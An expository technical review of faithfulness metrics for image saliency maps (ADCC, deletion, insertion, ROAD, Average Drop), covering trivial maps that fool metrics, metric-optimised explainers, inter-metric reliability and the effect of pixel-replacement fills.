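Coherency measures whether a saliency method produces the same map after the parts it marked as irrelevant are masked out. The method runs on the original picture, then on that picture multiplied by the first map. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Any method whose map doesn't depend on the picture, such as Fake-CAM, scores 100%.

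Complexity is the sum of the map's scores as a fraction of the largest possible sum, so it penalises maps that mark a lot. A map of zeros has the best possible Complexity. Average Drop penalises maps that leave out evidence, and a map of ones wins on it. With all three as fractions between 0 and 1,

ADCC = 3 / [ 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop) ]

ADCC, for which higher is better, is a harmonic mean, so it falls close to zero if any one of its parts does. Fake-CAM has a Complexity of almost exactly 1, which makes 1 − Complexity almost zero, and its ADCC is 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 100. The real methods scored between 46 and 82. Fake-CAM's score can be computed only because one corner pixel of its map is black. If the map were all ones, 1 − Complexity would be zero, and Coherency would be undefined because correlation is undefined for a constant map.

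ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low when any of its terms is near zero, but a trivial map of intermediate values can still score well. Domeniconi and colleagues built such a map, HalfCAM, which scores every pixel 0.5 except for one at 0 and one at 1. Those two pixels keep the others at 0.5 when the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before scoring. Masking with HalfCAM dims the photograph to half its brightness. If the classifier loses no confidence on the dimmed picture, Coherency is 1, Complexity 0.5 and Average Drop 0, so ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. The real methods that Poppi tested on ResNeXt-101 scored between 0.73 and 0.78.

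A darker map might score even higher. A uniform map of 0.3 that lowered the classifier's confidence by 10% would have an ADCC of 0.85, while the best real result in Poppi's tests was 0.82, for Score-CAM on VGG-16.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested three trivial maps on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures and four networks (ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny). The maps were HalfCAM, a map of random scores between 0 and 1, and a map with the same design as Fake-CAM. HalfCAM's scores on Average Drop and ADCC were similar to those of real methods such as Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM. All three trivial maps scored low on ROAD, which measures how much higher a network's confidence is when the least relevant pixels are removed first than when the most relevant are. They also scored low on ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop.

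ROAD's success here is unsurprising. In a flat or random map, "most relevant first" and "least relevant first" are both arbitrary orders, so removing pixels in either order does the same damage on average, and the difference is about zero. Any metric that uses only the pixel order should pass this test if it breaks ties fairly.

A harder test would be a map with a fixed bright spot in the middle. It would be just as independent of the classifier, but photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so removing the centre first would probably lower the classifier's confidence more than removing the edges first. Neither Poppi nor Domeniconi and colleagues tried such a map.

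### Using a metric as the target

A trivial map is a single guess at how to fool a metric, whereas direct optimisation tries thousands of maps and keeps whatever raises the score. Researchers usually do this to produce better maps, but their results also show which kinds of map score well when optimised heavily for a metric.

*Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) presents SyCAM, a program that searches for new CAM formulas. It adds and multiplies components of existing methods, such as gradients and the weights of Score-CAM, and keeps the formula that scores best on a chosen metric. The first trial used Average Drop and a VGG-16 classifier for PASCAL VOC. Given only gradients, SyCAM rediscovered Grad-CAM++, with a drop of 20.5%. With more components, it found a formula with a drop of 15.6%, slightly better than Score-CAM's 16.2%.

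The gains on curve-based metrics were tiny. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues ran twelve searches for formulas using their own versions of the deletion and insertion metrics, on three networks and 3,925 pictures from ten ImageNet classes. The best formula never beat the best existing method by more than 0.006, and five of the searches returned an existing method. On the two VGG networks, the best existing method was Ablation-CAM for deletion and Score-CAM for insertion. Ablation-CAM switches off each feature map in turn and weights it by the loss of confidence. The researchers chose and scored each formula on the same pictures with the same metric, so even these gains may not hold on new pictures.

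SyCAM can also optimise plausibility. For a classifier of COVID-19 X-rays, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues searched for formulas whose maps overlapped with the infected area that experts had outlined. Overlap rose from 0.188 to 0.197. They present this as a way to include expert knowledge, but note that using the metric means assuming that the classifier uses the outlined area. If the classifier uses something else, the search will favour formulas whose maps mark the outlined area anyway, and the doctor will not see what the classifier used.

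A CAM formula can only reweight a coarse grid of feature maps, so SyCAM has little room to raise the score. Two more recent methods, AHA (Schinagl and colleagues) and Ra-NEM (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*), have much more room. Both train a second network, called an explainer, to produce the map.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so a small change to a pixel's score usually leaves both metrics unchanged, and training has no gradient to follow. Both training methods therefore replace the strict ordering with a smooth approximation. Ra-NEM's training picks a random number k, keeps the map's top k pixels and replaces the rest with a fill. The explainer learns to keep the classifier's confidence high on the resulting image. Averaged over many values of k, this confidence approximates the area under the insertion curve.

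Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks. Their score is insertion minus deletion, so higher is better:

| Saliency method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |

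Training on a metric doesn't guarantee the best score on it. On the score it was trained for, Ra-NEM came first on three networks but fifth of nine methods on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map for each new picture without testing it on that picture, whereas RISE does. AHA shows a similar gap. On a ConvNeXt classifier, it had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.158 against 0.275) but a worse insertion score (0.608 against 0.627).

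### Scores on metrics outside the training

If an optimised map really marks the pixels that the classifier uses, it should also do well on metrics that had no part in making it. Schinagl and colleagues compared four methods on 5,000 pictures that a vision transformer classified with high confidence. AHA and MDA optimise the evaluation metrics, while TIS and ViT-CX do not. MAS is a variant of deletion and insertion that also takes the size of the scores into account. Higher is better in every column:

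| Saliency method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 |

AHA still ranks first on ROAD, but its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012. MDA goes from 0.059 ahead of TIS to 0.045 behind. A difference in scale between the two metrics probably doesn't explain these drops, because the scores of TIS and ViT-CX hardly change. Most of the advantage AHA and MDA had seems to have come from the particular way deletion and insertion remove pixels. The high MAS scores are weaker evidence than they look, since MAS uses much the same procedure and MDA adjusts the size of its scores as well as their order.

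MDA's lead on insertion also depended on the settings. On these 5,000 pictures, with a blur adapted to each picture as the fill, MDA scored 0.856 and TIS 0.761. In the earlier comparison on all 50,000 validation pictures, which averaged over black, grey and blurred fills, TIS was slightly ahead. Both the pictures and the fills changed, so we can't tell which change reversed the result.

In the same earlier comparison, AHA did far better than MDA on Average Drop, which was neither method's main target. AHA can adjust its explainer to a single picture with a few extra training steps on deletion and insertion. Three such steps lowered its Average Drop from 15.9% to 12.5%. Judging by the published examples, the steps also concentrated the maps on smaller regions, so the improvement didn't come from showing more of the picture, as it does with Fake-CAM.

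Møller and colleagues have good evidence that Ra-NEM doesn't depend on one fill. They trained a version for ConvNeXt with random noise as the only fill and tested it with black for deletion and blur for insertion. It scored 0.465, against 0.468 for a version trained with all three. They also blacked out pictures in the map's order until the predicted class changed. On ResNet50 this took 16.8% of the picture with Ra-NEM and 24.2% with RISE. The improvement is clear, but it was to be expected because the procedure is almost the same as deletion.

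Møller and colleagues also scrambled the classifier's weights to see whether Ra-NEM's maps changed. The maps changed almost completely, with an average rank correlation of 0.051 between the old and new versions. A method that just outlined the main object would have failed this check. However, Ra-NEM's explainer works from the classifier's internal representation of the picture, so scrambling the weights also scrambles the explainer's input. Møller and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising. They did not use metrics that compare scores with measured effects, such as faithfulness correlation, because Ra-NEM's scores are meant only as a ranking.

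Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, try to avoid overfitting to one metric by optimising ten faithfulness metrics at once, including deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation. They make maps with many existing methods, discard those that fall below a threshold on any of the ten metrics, and train an explainer on the rest. They judge the explainer by the same ten metrics. It had the best average rank on all twelve tasks, but on ImageNet that rank was between 3.3 and 4.4 out of 15 methods. Maps that were best on every metric would have given it an average rank of 1, so either the training didn't find such maps or they don't exist.

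### A better search or a fit to the metric

Guo and colleagues prove that one map can be best on all ten metrics if there is a map whose summed scores match the effects of removing patches as well as possible for every collection of sets of patches. Møller and colleagues need a related condition, monotonicity, which means that the best set of n pixels is always part of the best set of n + 1. Under this condition, the order with the highest insertion score gives the best set of pixels for every size. This is the strongest theoretical reason to see optimisation as a search for the pixels the classifier uses.

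A small change to the four-patch classifier breaks both conditions. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 if a and b are both present, 0.5 if c is present but a and b are not both present, and 0.1 otherwise. The best single patch to keep is c, but the best pair is a and b, so no ranking gives the best set at both sizes. The orders a, b, c, d and c, a, b, d both have an insertion score of 0.60, so optimising that score does not favour either one.

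Guo and colleagues' ideal map doesn't exist here either. Removing b alone lowers confidence more than removing c alone, so b needs the higher score. But removing a and c lowers confidence more than removing a and b, so c needs the higher score. Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many models. They argue that their method is still reasonable without it, because it looks for an order that works well across all sizes, even if that order isn't the best at each size.

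The design of AHA gives a reason to suspect that its maps are fitted to the metric. Schinagl and colleagues avoid ranking individual pixels during training because the explainer could then exploit fine pixel patterns to which the network happens to be vulnerable. Removing a few such pixels might destroy the classifier's confidence even though they contain nothing it normally relies on, so the score would improve while the map became more misleading. AHA therefore ranks the squares of a coarse grid, varies the grid's size and position at random, and penalises isolated peaks. These precautions are sensible, but they come from the designers' judgement of what a good map looks like, not from the deletion and insertion metrics.

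Schinagl and colleagues also report that AHA's maps match object outlines well, with an average precision of 0.790 against 0.705 for TIS. They take this as a sign that the maps are not an artefact of the training target. But overlap with the object measures plausibility, not whether the classifier uses those pixels, and the outlines may well come from DINOv3, the separate vision network that AHA's explainer uses to process the image.

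In their most useful test, they knew which cue the maps should mark. They added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and retrained a vision transformer, which then recognised every picture of sunglasses that had the circle. AHA's explainer had trained on the original classifier, so its first maps still marked the usual features of sunglasses. The maps moved towards the circle over up to five steps of optimising deletion and insertion on the altered classifier. Here, raising the score did lead to the pixels that the classifier had learned to use. Schinagl and colleagues show example pictures but give no success rate, and a single compact circle is about the easiest cue for a saliency method to find.

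## Reliability tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: how far the metrics agree

A metric that gives trivial maps low scores may still rank real saliency methods haphazardly. Tomsett and colleagues looked for this problem with a procedure from psychology, in which several raters give the same person a set of tests and researchers check whether the raters agree. In their version, the network replaces the person, the saliency methods replace the tests, and the images replace the raters.

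They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The network classified 86% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. They then made maps with four saliency methods. Sensitivity analysis uses the size of the gradient at each pixel, and gradient⊙input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the network's output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, and SHAP approximates Shapley values. As a control, they added an edge detector, which uses the picture but not the network.

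They scored all these maps with AOPC, in both MoRF and LeRF order, and with the faithfulness estimate. For AOPC they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one at a time, with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours. AOPC measures how much confidence the classifier loses, so a good map scores high under MoRF and low under LeRF.

### Do the pictures agree on a ranking?

Each picture yields a ranking of the saliency methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well these rankings match:

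alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that every picture gives the same ranking of the methods, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. With no ties and thousands of pictures, alpha nearly equals the average rank correlation between two pictures. With five methods, that correlation is 0.5 if the two rankings are the same except that first and third place are swapped, as are fourth and fifth.

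These are the values Tomsett and colleagues found, with 100 pixels removed for AOPC:

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

There is no strict threshold, but researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The best value here is 0.48, and it drops to 0.37 without the edge detector, because much of the agreement is that the edge detector is bad. Stopping the removals early may have lowered the values somewhat, since the same alpha was only 0.19 after 20 removals.

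The averages over all 10,000 pictures were still very precise, so AOPC can show which method scores better on average, but not which will score better on the next picture. This seriously limits its use to a doctor who has a single X-ray and its saliency map.

A low alpha isn't necessarily caused by a flaw in the metric, though. One saliency method may really be better on frogs and another on ships, and then even a perfect metric would rank the methods differently for the two classes. Tomsett and colleagues concede that it is very hard to separate the effects of the network, the saliency method and the metric.

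### Do the scores rise and fall together?

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether an image that scores high with one saliency method tends to score high with the others. AOPC in MoRF order was the most consistent, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.67 when they left out the edge detector. The faithfulness estimate had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.18.

This is a weak test, because a metric that ignored the map entirely would pass it perfectly. Gomez and Mouchère (2023) describe such a metric in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*. It works like deletion, but puts each patch back before removing the next, then averages the confidences. The order of removal no longer matters, so every map of the same picture gets the same score. The high correlations for AOPC may likewise mean only that the classifier's confidence drops easily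 on some pictures, whichever pixels are removed.

The most direct test is whether different metrics agree about the same maps. Tomsett and colleagues took the maps from one saliency method at a time and correlated the scores that two metrics gave them across all the pictures. Except in the last row, removed pixels got the mean colour:

| Pair of metrics | Sensitivity | Gradient⊙input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
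|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness estimate and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with random colours and MoRF with mean colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The correlation of 0.77 between MoRF and LeRF for SHAP probably means that the two metrics disagree. A good map should have a high AOPC under MoRF and a low one under LeRF, so the scores should correlate negatively if the metrics agree. Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing the sign of either score. If they reversed neither, SHAP tended to do badly under LeRF on the images where it did well under MoRF.

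Images would produce this pattern if the classifier's confidence fell quickly whether the most or the least relevant pixels were altered first. The frog results fit this explanation, since frog maps generally had better MoRF scores but worse LeRF scores than those of other classes. By the same reasoning, the negative correlations between the faithfulness estimate and LeRF have the right sign, but they are too small to count as agreement.

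### Why an edge detector did well

The average rankings conflicted too. Under MoRF, gradient⊙input came first with the mean colour and SHAP came first with random colours. Under LeRF, deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which does not use the network, had the best scores with both fills, and gradient⊙input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is that edges can stay visible after their pixels are painted over. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of even colour, such as sky. LeRF removes these areas first, and painting them in the mean colour takes away little that the network could use. Both methods score poorly under MoRF because painting over the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves the edge visible. Random colours destroy edges more thoroughly, and both methods got better MoRF scores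 when random colours replaced the mean colour.

The other cause is negative scores. Gradient⊙input and SHAP give a pixel a negative score if it seems to count against the class, and LeRF removes the most negative pixels first. If the scores are right, the network's confidence should rise. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the test pictures, so its confidence could hardly rise on those, though any damage to the picture could still lower it. Under LeRF, both methods did worse than a random order overall, but better than random on the 1,600 pictures where the confidence was at most 80%.

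*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) sorts metrics by the part of the map each one tests, which suggests a further reason. With 100 of 1,024 pixels removed, MoRF tests roughly the top tenth of the ranking and LeRF the bottom tenth. An edge detector may be good at finding pixels that don't matter, since a patch of plain sky seldom helps a classifier identify a ship. LeRF could then measure the bottom of the map correctly and still be a poor guide to which saliency method to use.

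Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one network on one task. They present the results as an illustration that such metrics *can* be unreliable, and advise users to repeat the checks on their own classifier. Gevaert and colleagues extended the work to 14 saliency methods and eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with 256 correctly classified pictures from each dataset. They also concluded that the metrics seem to measure different things, and that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports the same lack of agreement for classifiers of tabular data.

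### Average Drop beside the curves

Neither Tomsett and colleagues nor Gevaert and colleagues tested Average Drop. Gomez and Mouchère tested it along with deletion, insertion and five other metrics. They applied 12 saliency methods to ResNet-50 classifiers for five image collections, of birds, cars, aircraft, colonoscopies and human embryos. They computed Krippendorff's alpha, as Tomsett and colleagues had, using 100 to 200 test images from each collection.

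On the cars, Average Drop, which keeps the marked regions, had an alpha of 0.61, close to the usual threshold, and ranked the saliency methods fairly stably. A reversed version, which hides those regions and shows the rest, had an alpha of 0.07 on the same maps and pictures, and its ranking was almost random.

The alpha of 0.61 is a good result for reliability, but it isn't evidence of validity. If Gomez and Mouchère had added Fake-CAM to their 12 methods, it would probably have ranked at or near the top on most pictures. That consistency would have tended to raise alpha, just as the consistently low-ranked edge detector raised it for MoRF. Real methods that usually mark large areas could have a similar effect. But map size can't fully explain the 0.61, because it should also have made the ranking under the reversed mask more consistent.

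Gomez and Mouchère suspected that part of the problem was the classifier's erratic response to masked pictures. On the cars, its accuracy fell from 87.1% on ordinary pictures to 56.4% on pictures masked the way the metrics mask them. They trained new classifiers on both ordinary and masked pictures, with a training objective that discourages overconfidence. Accuracy on masked cars rose to 69.0%. The reversed metric's alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36, but Average Drop's fell from 0.61 to 0.50. Averaged over all metrics and datasets, alpha rose by about 0.07.

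So the classifier's response to masked pictures accounts for some of the inconsistency, though apparently not most of it. Retraining also produces a different classifier, and a saliency method that describes the retrained network well may not describe the original.

Gomez and Mouchère left the correlation between metrics for later work, so their study doesn't show whether Average Drop and the curve-based metrics rank the same methods highest. The ImageNet results of Schinagl and colleagues suggest they may not, since MDA scored better than Integrated Gradients on deletion and insertion but much worse on Average Drop.

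### Reliable scores from mosaics

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* presents metrics that remove no pixels. They use mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the class the map is supposed to explain. The assumption is that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class, so for a map of "tabby cat" on a mosaic of two cats and two sports cars, positive scores should fall on the cats and negative scores on the cars.

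One can then use the standard measures for classifiers. Precision is the share of all positive scores that falls on the two cat pictures. Sensitivity is the share of scores on the cat pictures that is positive, and specificity is the share of scores on the car pictures that is negative. Higher is better for all three.

The researchers computed alpha for four saliency methods that can give negative scores, with ResNet50 as the classifier. They used ImageNet mosaics of all 1,000 classes, an easy set of cats and cars, and a hard set of two very similar breeds of mountain dog:

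| Mosaics | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Two breeds of mountain dog | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Most of these values are much higher than those Tomsett and colleagues reported. On ImageNet, the values for all seven metrics ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. With VGG11, an older and smaller network, the range was 0.52 to 0.67.

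The dog mosaics show that a high alpha can be misleading. The researchers chose two breeds they expected the network to have trouble telling apart, so the saliency maps should barely distinguish them. Yet sensitivity and specificity are most reliable on these mosaics. The likely reason is that each saliency method tends to produce a particular balance of positive and negative scores. The maps of B-cos, a type of network built to produce its own explanations, contain hardly any negative scores, while those of Integrated Gradients contain roughly equal amounts of both. A map with positive scores everywhere would get perfect sensitivity. Ranking the methods by sensitivity then gives nearly the same order on every mosaic, wherever the scores fall.

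Precision would penalize that map, but the researchers point out that a map marking just one pixel in one of the right photographs would get a perfect precision score. They also compared the rankings from the different metrics, though only by eye, and found that they usually differed. Even reliable metrics therefore don't settle which saliency method to choose. B-cos, for instance, had high precision but a specificity near zero.

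### A random map among the best

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared 14 metrics, including six for faithfulness but not Average Drop. They scored nine real saliency methods on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with another ResNet-50. They also scored three dummy maps: random scores, an edge detector, and a bright spot fixed in the centre of every picture.

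The tests used Kendall's tau to compare metrics. This is a rank correlation based on how many pairs of methods two metrics put in the same order. Twelve methods make 66 pairs. The highest agreement between faithfulness metrics was on ImageNet with ResNet-50, where faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate had a tau of 0.82, agreeing on 60 of the 66 pairs. With VGG-16 they agreed on 57. These two metrics are similar, since both compare a map's scores with measured falls in confidence. On CIFAR-10, two versions of deletion, one that removes pixels and one that removes patches, agreed on 59 pairs. But no two faithfulness metrics had a statistically significant correlation on every classifier and dataset.

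Metrics for properties other than faithfulness did much better. Two measures of how concentrated a map is had a tau between 0.94 and 1.0 in all three settings. This kind of comparison can therefore detect agreement where it exists, so the poor results for faithfulness are stronger evidence of real disagreement.

The dummy maps scored surprisingly well. With ResNet-50, both versions of deletion ranked the random map among the better methods, although a metric that depends on pixel order would be expected to expose it. A random order scatters small holes over the whole picture, which probably disrupts the classifier faster than removing one compact region. Stassin and colleagues note that the grainy maps of gradient methods usually beat smoother ones for a similar reason, and advise using these metrics only to compare methods with similar-looking maps. ROAD gave random maps low scores, which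 shows that it is less affected by this problem.

Poppi and Domeniconi and colleagues left out the bright spot, which is the harder test. On one metric, which counts how often confidence rises as increasingly important pixels are restored, the spot came first or last depending on the dataset. None of the six faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummies low on every classifier and dataset.

### What disagreement can prove

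If two metrics measure the same property but rank two saliency methods in opposite orders, at least one metric is wrong, and the disagreement doesn't show which. Both could also be right because they measure different properties, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues.

This can happen even when removing patches causes no side effects at all. Take again the four-patch classifier whose confidence is 0.9 if a and b are both present, 0.5 if c is present without that pair, and 0.1 otherwise. Two maps differ only in whether they put a or c first:

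| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b, d | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| c, a, b, d | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Deletion gives a better score to the map that starts with patch a, because removing a does the most immediate damage. Insertion gives a better score to the map that starts with patch c, because c is the most useful patch on its own. Both scores are correct, and they disagree because of how the classifier uses the patches.

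The same explanation may account for some of the contradictions on real networks. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, report that deletion and insertion contradicted each other on CIFAR-10 and on medical images, and treat this as a reason to replace both. Their metric adds a faint copy of the map to the picture and counts the map as faithful if the classifier's accuracy falls. The plain gradient scored best, as they had expected, but the proof by Yeh and colleagues had already indicated that the gradient is the best map for tiny changes. The new metric avoids the contradiction by measuring a property that favours one kind of map.

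Some of these results reflect faults in the metrics rather than differences in what they target. No sensible definition of faithfulness would rank a random map among the best methods, or make a method's rank depend on whether an edge remains visible after pixels are replaced with grey.

Even if the metrics agreed, that would be weak evidence that they are valid. MoRF with random colours and MoRF with the mean colour correlate fairly well, but they remove the same pixels in the same order, so they could easily share a mistake. A clearer example is in Stassin and colleagues' ImageNet results, where two metrics that measure how little a map changes when the picture changes slightly agreed almost perfectly, and both ranked the bright spot in the centre first. That ranking is correct for stability because the spot never moves, but anyone who took the agreement as a sign of faithfulness would have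 chosen a map unrelated to the classifier.

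## Changing what replaces a removed pixel

A classifier needs a full grid of numbers as input, so removing a pixel means replacing it with another value. The usual choices are black, the mean colour, a blur or random noise. Each can itself change the classifier's confidence. A black square on a photograph of a dog hides part of the dog, but it also makes the photograph an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. The Average Drop, deletion and insertion metrics can't separate these two effects.

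Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this side effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures classified 76.68% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on altered pictures got 63.53% right. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most pictures, and the original network probably failed mainly because the altered pictures were unlike anything in its training. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* added random masking to a comparison of saliency methods and similarly concluded that confidence falls both because information is lost and because the remaining pixels are isolated.

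### An artefact on the four-patch classifier

Suppose the additive classifier, p = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b, also loses 0.5 of its confidence when patch d is blackened, down to a minimum of 0.1, even though it doesn't use patch d. Perhaps a black square in that corner resembles part of an object from another class. The whole picture still gets 0.9, and the correct order remains a, b, c, d. The table compares this order with one that wrongly puts d first.

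| Cost of blackening d | Order | Confidence during deletion | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a, b, c, d | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0 | d, a, b, c | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | a, b, c, d | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | d, a, b, c | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.50 |

With the artefact, the wrong order gets the better score on both metrics. The error is larger for insertion, which starts from a black picture here. The correct order restores d last, so the black square keeps the confidence low until the final step. Checking deletion against insertion would not reveal the error, because the two agree. Average Drop has the same fault. A map that marks only a and b leaves d black and causes a drop of 56%, while a map that also marks d causes no drop.

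The saliency map is meant to explain the classifier's answer for an ordinary picture, which has no black square at d. So although blackening d changes the output, this doesn't show that d matters to that answer.

### How the ranking changes with the fill

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, argue that any choice of fill favours some saliency methods over others. They used deletion to score more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet50 as the classifier. They repeated the scoring with each of 11 fills, including single colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and pictures with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one fill to another, and it did so again with a vision transformer, on 6,000 maps and nine fills.

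Picard and colleagues also prove that the best method can depend on the fill even for a linear classifier, whose output is a constant plus the sum of each pixel's value times a fixed weight. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by its value times its weight, so the best deletion order ranks the pixels by that product. Gradient⊙input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all give this order on a linear classifier. Adding random noise to the pixel instead changes the output by an average amount that depends only on the weight.

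Suppose one pixel has value 0.9 and weight 1, and another has value 0.1 and weight 2. Blackening them lowers the output by 0.9 and 0.2 respectively, so a saliency map should rank the first pixel higher. If each pixel is instead darkened by 0.1, the output falls by 0.1 and 0.2, so the map should rank the second pixel higher.

Picard and colleagues make a slip in their proof for noise. They conclude that plain gradients, which equal the weights, get the lowest deletion score when the noise lies between 0 and 1. But such noise brightens pixels, and brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so the reverse order would score lowest. Their conclusion holds for noise that darkens pixels. The main point holds in either case, because the pixel's own value no longer affects the best order. Yeh and colleagues had proved something similar for infidelity, where each kind of change has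 its own best map. Both orders in the example are correct, but for different changes to the picture, and the word "remove" doesn't specify which change to make.

On ResNet50, insertion ranked the methods much more consistently across the 11 fills than deletion did, but Picard and colleagues don't count this in its favour. At each step, they measured the distance between the network's internal representation of the picture and that of the nearest training picture. By this measure, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution pictures, while most of the deletion score came from pictures close to the training data. They suggest that a map scores well on insertion if it quickly restores enough of the picture to make it look normal, and that this depends little on the fill. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out that the ranking is stable because it is correct. Insertion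 was less stable with the vision transformer.

### Breast scans with black, white and missing patches

A badly chosen fill can hide the differences between saliency methods altogether. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, then used deletion to score saliency maps for 116 test scans. They replaced the deleted pixels with black patches, white patches or patches set to the scan's own minimum intensity. Black and white were both far outside the normal range of intensities.

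Their fourth option, attention masking, needs no fill. A vision transformer passes information between patches, and attention masking excludes the removed patches from that exchange. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, while Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine gradients with the strength of the connections between patches.

| Saliency method | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
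|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the 95% confidence interval of every method overlaps that of the random order. A likely reason is that the first few black patches ruined the classifier's response wherever they were placed. All the scores in this column are close to 0.33, which is the confidence, averaged over the classes, of a three-class classifier that gives every scan the same output.

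Poolpol and colleagues' figures show saliency methods performing much like random masking only when the replacement is black, though they conclude this for fixed-intensity replacement in general. With white patches, the two best methods clearly beat the random order, and with the minimum intensity all of them do. Attention masking gives the widest separation, so it is a good choice for transformers. It isn't possible on convolutional networks, and a transformer may still respond oddly to missing patches if it was never trained with them.

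The best-scoring method also depended on how much of the deletion curve they counted. Over the whole curve with attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336. Over the first 30% of the steps, which remove only the most salient regions, Gradient Attention Rollout did better, with 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. On insertion, Grad-CAM had the better average both over the whole curve and over the first 30%. The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, so the comparison is still valid, but the ranking may be different for a better one.

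### What a good fill would have to do

Picard and colleagues say a fill should remove the information in the region it covers and keep the picture close to the training data. They measured the first by how far the classifier's logits fell as the fill covered more of the picture, and the second by the distance to the nearest training picture. None of the existing fills did well on both, and those that removed more information also moved the picture further from the training data. Some fills weren't neutral, since ResNet50 often assigned a picture made entirely of the fill to a class with high confidence.

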